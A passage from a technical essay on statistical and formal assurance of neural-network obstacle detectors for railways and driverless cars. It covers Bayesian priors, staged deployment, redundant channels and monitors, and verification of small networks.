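| 94% | 0.19/r | 220 | 2,200 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor with a 50% prior must test for about as long as the zero-failure bound requires, and a more sceptical one must test for longer. An assessor with a 95% prior needs no test, so the claim rests entirely on the prior. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, raising the prior from 90% to 95% replaces 8,500 years of testing, yet few experts could say which of the two figures better describes their belief.

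A 95% confidence level also leaves a 5% chance that the detector is worse than claimed, with no limit on how much worse. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, considers an assessor who is 90% sure that the failure probability is 10⁻⁷ but thinks it could otherwise be 10⁻². The average, weighted by the assessor's confidence, is about 10⁻³, which is ten thousand times 10⁻⁷.

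Testing removes this kind of doubt quickly. In an example from the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. Before any test, the expert must allow for just over a 1% chance of failure on the next demand, because the system might be one that always fails. After 50 failure-free demands, this worst-case probability falls to 5.7 in 10,000.

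Careful development sometimes produces very bad systems. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) mentions the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission and that a single realistic test would have exposed.

The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that minimises confidence in a failure-rate limit differs from the one that maximises the average failure rate. An analyst who uses one in place of the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

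### Can a neural network be free of dangerous faults?

Confidence that a system has no faults is useful because the assurance it gives does not weaken as the system is used more. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a car model that sells a million copies, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if the system fails on only one trip in a billion, there is a 5% chance that no car ever has a failure. If the system has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous fault, the chance of no failure is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

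Bertolino and Strigini find such a belief plausible when the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and its developers have checked it thoroughly. They also find it plausible when the claim covers only certain kinds of failure, which the developers have rigorously excluded.

An obstacle detector that uses a neural network fits neither description. Its developers train it on a sample of images and expect it to get some new ones wrong. On an open railway line, the probability that it would never miss an obstacle is practically zero, and an assessor who starts with a prior probability of zero gains nothing from the formula. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, likewise consider fault-freeness generally implausible for vehicle controls that rely heavily on machine learning.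 Fault-freeness is more plausible for a simple backup channel that stops the train or car.

A weaker prior allows for some failures. The assessor believes, with 90% probability, that the failure rate is at most a small value ε. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls this "quasi-perfection". The least favourable prior now places the 90% at ε instead of zero, and the test takes:

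t ≈ 0.75/(r − ε)

If the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour and ε is a tenth of it, the assessor needs 8.3 million failure-free hours, hardly more than if their prior belief were that the detector is perfect. If ε is half the limit, the requirement rises to 15 million hours. If ε equals the limit, no amount of testing is enough. An assessor who is 90% confident that a detector meets its target, and can say nothing more precise, will still be 90% confident after any number of failure-free hours, because the true rate might be exactly at the limit or just above it.

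To benefit from testing, an assessor therefore needs a prior belief about a stricter limit than the one in the claim. Such a belief is hard to form for a neural network, because the assessor can't say that the network is completely correct, only that it certainly has faults but almost never fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that experts would be less willing to say this about a complex system than to say "they got it completely right" about a simple one.

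Such a prior is easier to defend for a modest target. Suppose earlier trials justify 90% confidence that a detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the detector meets the German proposal's limit of 1% failure on demand, testers then need about 83 further encounters without a miss, instead of the 300 they would need without the prior. They cannot count the earlier trials among the 83. The same prior is useless for a limit of 3 misses in 10,000, which is stricter than the 1 in 1,000 it supports.

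### Where a 90% prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that later turned out to have no dangerous faults. According to Bertolino and Strigini, a company has usually produced too few similar programs for this, and nobody collects the statistics even where the claim is plausible.

Littlewood and Strigini object that even a perfect record gives limited confidence in the next product. If a process has produced n successful programs and no unsuccessful ones, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next program succeeds is:

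P(next program succeeds) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This follows from treating every possible success rate of the process as equally plausible at the start. Eight successes give 90%, 18 give 95% and 98 give 99%. The assessor must also know that the earlier programs succeeded. If success means a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, showing this with the zero-failure bound takes 300 million failure-free hours for each program.

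One possible reply to this objection is that a 90% prior is already useful, because testing can supply the rest of the confidence. A developer with eight real successes therefore needs less testing. Assessors can also use evidence from more than one company's products. Bertolino and Strigini propose recording how often a given verification method has missed faults wherever developers have used it. The formula also assumes that the assessor knows nothing specific about the new program, but a very simple design or a mathematical proof may justify more confidence than the record alone.

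These replies are weaker for neural networks. Few networks have served in safety functions for long, and it is unclear which ones count as similar. Two detectors may share a design and a training procedure but miss different obstacles because their training data differ.

Experts can also disagree about process evidence even when there is plenty of it. The British nuclear reactor Sizewell B has a software-based protection system that was originally meant to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report that in the early 1990s industry experts could not agree whether the development records and analysis supported this figure. A review of the whole plant showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this target on the qualitative evidence, and statistical testing later supported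 it.

Safety assessments of whole systems can be wrong too. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini's remedy is a "backup claim", a weaker claim that rests on different facts and would still hold if the main claim were false. In the example with a 10% doubt about a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, a reliable backup claim of 10⁻⁴ would reduce the average failure probability from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

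### What a prior is worth to driverless cars

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's question of how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They extended the work in 2020. Their prior is a belief that the cars cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers.

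| Belief, before road testing, that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they match human drivers |
|---|---|
| RAND calculation, no prior | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The 90% is illustrative and does not come from data on a real car. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company might justify it with simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It would still be a remarkable belief about a car that has not yet driven on public roads, and the saving of 206 million miles depends on it.

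Modest targets are much easier to reach. If a vehicle in a restricted area is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and prior evidence gives 90% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles, the required test falls from about 3,000 miles to fewer than 1,000.

A company that relies on a strong prior must drive many more miles if a death occurs during the test. To support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after one death, the cars must drive 3.9 billion miles in all, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. This is because the company's 90% belief that the cars meet the goal covers every rate from the goal down to 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at that lowest rate, where a death would be extremely unlikely, so a death counts heavily against the belief. If the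 company could justify placing the 90% at the goal itself, the total would be about 1.1 billion miles. Most of the extra distance therefore comes from uncertainty about how far below the goal the rate would be if the cars met it.

### Staged deployment

An operator's more immediate question may be whether a component can run safely for another year, rather than whether it meets its lifetime target. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) study the common practice of starting with a few vehicles and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong. They call this "confidence bootstrapping" and use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how fast the fleet may grow.

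The main quantity is the *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which the assessor has the required confidence that no accident will happen. It equals the amount of accident-free operation so far multiplied by a factor that depends on the prior.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation with 95% confidence of no accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past operation |
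| 82% | equal to past operation |
| 90% | 3 times past operation |
| 92% | 5 times past operation |

A completely ignorant observer, by comparison, gives a system only an even chance of surviving as long again.

In one example, an operator runs five vehicles in a controlled environment, such as a mine, for two years. With a 92% prior, these 120 vehicle-months justify another 600, which would last five vehicles ten years. If the operator instead adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months. Further accident-free operation keeps extending the justified period, but a shorter period leaves less time to gather that evidence.

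This calculation assumes that the system may be free of dangerous faults, which is unrealistic for a car that relies on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues propose an approximation for the early stages. Suppose the operator is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and requires 90% confidence in each stage. Over the first million kilometres, a rate of 10⁻⁸ adds at most a 1% risk of an accident, so the operator can treat the rate as zero. The operator may then run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 vehicle-months, the operator can run another 39, or about four months with nine cars.

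For a train's obstacle detector with a possible failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same 1% margin covers 100,000 hours, or a year's service for 20 trains. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the zero-failure bound is still 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 300 times the target. Staged deployment can keep the risk of each early step within an agreed limit long before anyone can show that the detector meets its target.

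The method is of little use once accidents occur. In the simplest version, a single accident proves that the system has a fault and removes all confidence. That is reasonable early on, but a large fleet will eventually have an accident even if its accident rate is acceptable. The first stage also has no operating record, so its safety depends on the prior alone. The calculation also requires that neither the system nor its use changes, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that makers of driverless cars update them too often for this to hold for long.

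### Carrying evidence across software changes

IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still useful evidence, though weaker. They propose that the assessor state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and include it in the prior.

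They list several grounds for such a belief. The developers may have removed known defects, in which case the remaining doubt depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. Or the developers may have added an independent safety monitor, so that the new system can fail only where the old one did. Removing defects is a weak ground for a network, because retraining can cause new failures. Adding a monitor is a stronger one, provided that the network itself stays the same.

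Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of this belief for a driverless car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. With the 90% prior, that distance was just enough to support the claim that the old version was as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

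With 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the 90% prior applies only to the old version and the assessor knows only how the new one compares with it. If the evidence behind the prior also covers the new version, the assessor would do better to start again from that prior.

A longer record for the old version does not always help either. After a very long run without a death, the old version may have been exceptionally good, and the new one could be much worse and still be consistent with the assessor's 20% doubt. Beyond a certain point, each additional mile driven by the old version increases the number of miles the new one needs.

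In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) let the assessor hold a prior about the contexts before and after a change. In their example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, where difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of all scenarios. The aim is to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

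Some analysts look instead at the trend over many updates. Test drivers of driverless cars take over less often as the software matures, and a reliability growth model can predict how this will continue. Zhao and colleagues consider such predictions useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety decisions. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes overlook a danger, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of risk. Also, if the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure.

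## Can redundant channels and monitors reach a rate that no single network can?

Neither testing nor prior evidence can support a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a single neural network in any practical time. Designers therefore combine several components, each with a failure rate high enough to verify by testing, so that the system fails only if several fail at once. Railways have done this with conventional software. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish system around Gothenburg in which two programs did the same job, and the signals turned red if their results differed. How much this approach lowers the failure rate depends on whether the components fail on the same inputs.

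### Three versions and a vote

Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and a voter accepts any answer that at least two versions give. The system then fails only when two or more versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is:

P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

The 3 in 3p² is the number of possible pairs of versions. If p is one in a million, the system fails about 3 times in a trillion executions. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) convert this to about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for a program that runs once a second. Testers can support the one-in-a-million figure for a single version with three million failure-free runs, which take 35 days at that speed. Testing the whole system against the hourly rate would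 take more than 30,000 years.

If the three versions always fail on the same inputs, however, the vote changes nothing, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

### Joint failures must be rare too

Butler and Finelli show that if we cannot assume versions fail independently, adding versions does not make the required failure rate testable. The system fails whenever two of the three versions fail together, so the probability that a given pair fails together cannot exceed the probability of system failure. If the system may fail only once in 10⁹ hours, each of the three pairs may fail together at most once in 10⁹ hours, and no practical test can demonstrate such a rate.

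Strictly, this proves only that joint failures must be rare, not that someone has to measure them. Butler and Finelli concede that there might be another way to determine the system's failure rate, but they consider it very unlikely. The formula does not multiply the joint probabilities by another small number that would make them negligible.

They also warn against inferring independence from a test that shows no joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁷. Voting has still made this system a hundred times more reliable than a single version, but the test does not support the further factor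 of 300 that the engineer claims.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

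The programs were good. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on 702 inputs in a million. The table compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently, which is calculated from the published failure counts.

| Event, per million inputs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 27 versions fail | 127 | 1,255 |
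| At least three of the 27 fail | fewer than 1 | 704 |
| At least two of three versions picked at random fail | about 1 | 37 |

Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Voting among three versions would still have reduced failures from 702 in a million to 37, a nineteenfold improvement, as the last row of the table shows. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

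Shared teaching does not explain the shared failures, since one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and a program from California failed on all of them. Some of the faults behind joint failures were mistakes that anyone might make. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

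Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and the result strictly applies only to this problem, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models have made them easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may well have more in common than the 27 students' programs did.

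### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a model that expresses this as a formula for two *channels*, meaning two components that do the same job side by side:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

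Here θ_A is the difficulty of an input for channel A, the probability that a channel developed like A fails on it, and θ_B is the same for channel B. The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties, which is positive if inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 1 obstacle in 100 stands in front of a low sun, and that each of two camera-based detectors misses 10% of these obstacles and no others. Each detector then misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which of the obstacles in low sun each detector misses, both miss 1% of them, which is 1 in 10,000 of all obstacles. This is a hundred times the rate of 1 in a million that would follow if the detectors' misses were independent across all obstacles, because low sun makes both detectors more likely to miss.

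The covariance can also be negative. If the second detector uses radar, the sun does not affect it, though it may miss a kind of obstacle that a camera sees easily. If no obstacle is hard for both, they never miss the same one, which is better than independence. This is the main reason for combining different kinds of sensor instead of adding cameras. Mixing sensors does not help with a cause that affects all of them, such as an obstacle hidden behind a bend.

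Neural networks have additional reasons to share errors. Developers often train different networks on the same public images, with labels that follow the same rules. If the images contain no fallen trees, none of the networks will have trained on an example of one, whatever its structure. Using different sensors does not remove this problem either, since developers may record the camera and laser data during the same drives.

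At modest failure rates, developers can measure how much two networks' failures depend on each other by running both on the same recorded obstacles. If each network misses 4% of 10,000 obstacles and their failures are independent, both should miss the same obstacle about 16 times, so 100 joint misses would clearly show dependence. This method does not work at the rates that matter most. If each network missed 1 obstacle in 10,000, independent failures would produce only about one joint miss in 100 million obstacles, a rate that testers could not check.

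### Six cameras on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to apply redundancy to railway obstacle detection. They calculate that a detector with six camera channels, each of which misses 4% of obstacles, would miss 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ obstacles per hour, far below their target of 10⁻⁷.

The six channels form three modules of two. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. It therefore runs into danger only if all six channels miss the same obstacle. If the channels are independent, one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 of obstacles, or 16 in 10,000, and all three miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice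 a day, which gives the hourly rate:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The paper reports a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but the same formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final result does not depend on the reported figure.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each channel misses no more than 4% of obstacles. Published results suggest that neither kind of channel currently achieves less than 2%.
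- The two channels in a module miss obstacles independently, and so do the three modules.
- When fog, snow or sand blinds the cameras, at least one channel in a module recognises this and the train stops.
- The voters, processors and communication links contain no systematic faults.
- The train travels at no more than 120 km/h, because no reliable failure data exist for higher speeds.

Most of these assumptions could be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion. If each channel missed 10% of obstacles instead of 4%, the same multiplication would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The assumed number of obstacles also seems cautious, since the Serbian drivers' recollections suggest one in about 3,000 hours. But an error in the independence assumption could change the conclusion. The next table shows what happens if all six channels miss a small share of obstacles for a common reason.

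| Share of obstacles that all six channels miss for a common reason | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in a million | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 in 100, so that the channels always fail together | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

The detector fails to meet its target if the common share exceeds about 1 obstacle in 800,000. To rule that out by testing, at 95% confidence, testers would need 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. Redundancy almost certainly makes the detector better, but it does not make direct testing any faster, because a single-channel detector with the same target would need just as many obstacles.

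### Can the proposed independence test help?

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence and propose a statistical test. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are associated across many images. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

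That conclusion does not follow, because the test compares how the channels reach their answers, not when they are wrong. One channel might recognise people by their legs and the other by their heads. Their essential pixels would differ, but if fog hid a person in grey clothing from head to foot, both channels could miss them. Conversely, two good detectors will both rely on pixels that belong to the obstacle, so they could fail the test even if they rarely made the same mistake.

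The test is also too weak to support the claim. A chi-squared test that finds no association shows only that any association was too small to detect with the images available, and a common blind spot of 1 obstacle in 100,000 would barely affect the test result. The test covers only the two channels within a module, but the result also depends on the three modules being independent. Gleirscher and colleagues base that independence on different training and different image-processing software. Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted the same reasoning for separately written programs.

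A direct count of joint misses would be better evidence. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the channels fail independently, two channels should both miss about 16 obstacles in 10,000, and a few thousand recorded obstacles would show whether the actual rate is close to that. Testers could also check three channels, where the expected rate is 64 in a million. For all six it is 4 in a billion, which is too rare to count in testing, so the last steps of the multiplication would remain an extrapolation.

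Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so a false alarm in one channel is enough to stop it on a clear track. The calculation gives no rate for such false alarms because its model contains only obstacles and degraded images. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults.

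### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the independence problem by pairing a complex channel A, which sometimes fails, with a channel B so simple that its developers can plausibly claim it has no dangerous fault. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. The idea arose from the Sizewell B reactor, where a simple hard-wired system backs up about 100,000 lines of protection software.

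For channel B, the assessor estimates the probability that it contains any dangerous fault, instead of how often it fails. A fault-free B always acts when it should, so the system can fail on a demand only if A fails and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about a faulty B, namely that it fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

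P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B has a fault)

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has 1 chance in 100 of containing a fault, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Supporting A's figure takes 3,000 failure-free demands, whereas supporting the system's figure directly would take 300,000. The failure rates of two ordinary channels can't be multiplied this way, because a demand on which A fails is probably a hard one, and a fallible B is then more likely to fail on it too.

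The formula treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor has only estimates, and one misunderstanding can undermine both. If A fails in testing because its developers misread a safety requirement, the assessor has reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add to the product a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. With C included, the example gives about 2 failures in 100,000 demands.

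This allowance soon dominates the result. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with B's chance of being faulty cut tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. The system's failure probability falls only from 2 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby say this could mean either that claims of much better than 1 in 100,000 deserve suspicion, or that a single allowance is too crude because it mixes real common causes with doubts about the assessor's own estimates.

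An alternative avoids the allowance by working with confidence levels. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B has less than 1 chance in 10,000 of being faulty. Multiplying the two bounds gives 10⁻⁸, and adding the 5% and 10% doubts gives 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The argument puts no limit on the failure probability within the remaining 15%.

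The estimate for B is the weaker of the two inputs. Littlewood and Rushby think that thorough analysis can justify a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 that B has a fault, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such numbers. The estimate is a prior belief and is as hard to justify as any other. A single failure of B in testing would also invalidate it, by proving that B has a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a second channel that is quasi-perfect, meaning that it almost never fails.

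For an obstacle detector, even the cautious result would easily meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a train meets an obstacle once in 3,000 hours, missing 2 in 100,000 obstacles amounts to 7 × 10⁻⁹ misses per hour. But it is hard to find a simple channel that could plausibly never miss an obstacle.

### What a monitor needs

In many designs, the second channel is a *monitor*. It has the smaller job of checking the main channel and intervening if something looks dangerous, rather than performing the function itself. Salako and Muhammad describe the usual arrangement in a driverless car. A learned main channel proposes a manoeuvre, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback channel brings the car to a low-risk state after a rejection. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to need such measures because single learned components can reach only the lower levels of safety integrity.

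Littlewood and Rushby's bound also applies here, with an hourly rate in place of a probability on demand. Suppose the main channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss such a failure. The combination's dangerous failure rate is then at most one in ten million hours, plus an allowance for anything the two share. Testing the main channel to its rate of one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours, which a fleet of trains could complete in days.

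The monitor needs a checkable condition that separates safe from dangerous situations. Two incidents that Littlewood and Rushby discuss show how hard this can be even without AI. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated such readings as a sign of a failed data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers intended, but they had not allowed for a real roll that fast, so even a perfect implementation of their design would have triggered the reset.

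In the other incident, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe in 2005 for lack of fuel. Other tanks held plenty, but the commands to move it never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low level in the engines' tanks, but the warning computer used its signal only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised the alarm much earlier. They recommend taking the conditions to monitor from the system's safety case, since software often meets its detailed requirements while the system as a whole is in danger.

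A monitor also needs reliable inputs, which should not come from the component it checks. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering its angle-of-attack readings. Airbus flight controls use diverse software and have an excellent record, but this sensor processing had no diverse backup.

Finally, the monitor's intervention must put the system in a safe state. A train can usually stop, which makes railways a better setting for monitors than aviation, where another system has to take over the lost function. But false alarms cause needless stops. If a monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in a million, it stops the train about once every 28 hours of running. Designers may make the monitor less sensitive to reduce these stops, but it will then miss more real dangers.

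### Why perception is hard to check

A speed monitor is straightforward. It brakes if the train's measured speed exceeds the permitted speed, and developers may be able to prove that such a program is correct. Checking that there is no obstacle on the track is different, because it requires the same ability to interpret a scene that the network was supposed to provide.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the checker uses the car's own speed, the distance to a tracked object and the speed at which the two approach each other. It can detect that the car is about to brake too late to avoid a pedestrian. But if the tracked objects come from the main channel's perception and that channel missed the pedestrian, the checker has no distance to evaluate and approves the manoeuvre, even if its own program has no faults.

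Designers can give the monitor its own sensor and a simple rule, such as stopping the train if a laser scanner detects anything more than 30 centimetres high between the rails. The program may well be free of faults, but the rule would miss a person lying flat. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a monitored condition matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so it is a matter of reliability rather than perfection. The multiplication that works for a possibly fault-free channel then no longer applies, and the covariance between the two channels' difficulties matters again, because a person lying flat may also be hard for the camera network to detect.

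Other monitors check the network instead of the track. Thomas and Conrad list *out-of-distribution checking*, which looks for inputs unlike those in the training data and might recognise an unusual scene in which the network is likely to fail. But such a monitor is also a fallible statistical component, and testing it takes a lot of data. Suppose the network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the developers want to show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at least 99% of these misses. They need about 300 misses, all of them caught. Collecting that many takes about 300,000 encounters with obstacles, as many as they would need to test the combined system directly against a limit of 1 miss in 100,000. They can provoke misses instead, but then they learn only how the monitor handles the kinds of miss they know how to provoke.

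Thomas and Conrad also propose checking the network against independent information such as maps and the train's position. If the map shows a signal 300 metres ahead and the network does not detect it, the train can slow down. The check would reveal a dirty lens or thick fog, but not a network that detects signals well but misses people in grey clothing.

A more promising approach is to require evidence that the track is clear. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) considers two types of safeguard for AI-based trains. A safety shield blocks actions that would break a stated rule, and certified control requires the complex channel to supply evidence that a simpler program can check. To show that the track is clear, the channel could supply laser reflections from the rails along the whole braking distance. An obstacle covering the rails would interrupt the reflections,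 so the monitor would not need to recognise the obstacle. This would work only within the laser's range, and it would miss a person who was standing between the rails without blocking the laser, or beside the track and about to cross.

Some misses will get past every such check. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Impact and Overrun Detection in Automated Rail Transport* (2025) argues that driverless trains on open lines also need a system that registers when they have hit or run over something, which cameras, radar and laser scanners cannot reliably do. Such a system cannot prevent the first collision, but it can stop the train afterwards. It would also reveal obstacles that the detector missed and recorded as clear track.

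## What can mathematical proof establish about a neural network?

A proof can cover every input in a set, while testing covers only the inputs that testers tried. Engineers cannot prove that a train's obstacle detector never misses a person, mainly because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. Such a proof would remove the need for millions of failure-free test hours. Engineers have proved much more about networks that take a few measured numbers as input, such as distance and speed.

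### Covering every input in a range

A very small network is enough to show how such a proof works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and calculates its output y in three steps:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose x1 is between 0.6 and 0.8, x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the network is safe as long as y stays at or above a certain limit.

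If the limit is 0.301, the network is unsafe, but only in a corner near x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3 that makes up 1/80,000 of the possible inputs. A test with 1,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing that corner.

*Interval bounds* avoid sampling by following the whole range of inputs through the network:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h1.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1.
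3. y is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

This proves that y is at least 0.2 for every permitted input. The true minimum is 0.3. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 = 0.6, with the largest h2, which requires x1 = 0.8.

If the limit is 0.28, interval bounds cannot settle whether y can fall below it. *Branch and bound* then splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates new bounds for each. When x1 is between 0.6 and 0.7, x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so h2 is zero and y is at least 0.3. When x1 is between 0.7 and 0.8, h1 is at least 0.4 and h2 is at most 0.1, so y is again at least 0.3. This proves that y never falls below 0.3. Splitting could never prove a limit of 0.301, and a good tool would find a *counterexample*, such as x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3.

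A tool can also split a ReLU into two cases, one for negative input and one for positive. Each case is easier to analyse, but 300 ReLUs could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools therefore try to tighten their bounds before they split. One way is to enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −0.3 and 0.1, ReLU(z) is at most 0.25(z + 0.3). Replacing h2 with this line gives y ≥ 0.75 · x1 − 1.25 · x2 + 0.175, which is at least 0.25.

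| Method | Proved lower limit of y |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.2 |
| Straight-line bounds | 0.25 |
| Interval bounds after splitting x1 at 0.7 | 0.3 |
| True minimum | 0.3 |

### Collision avoidance networks

Research on such proofs grew rapidly with work on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for typical aircraft computers. Engineers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

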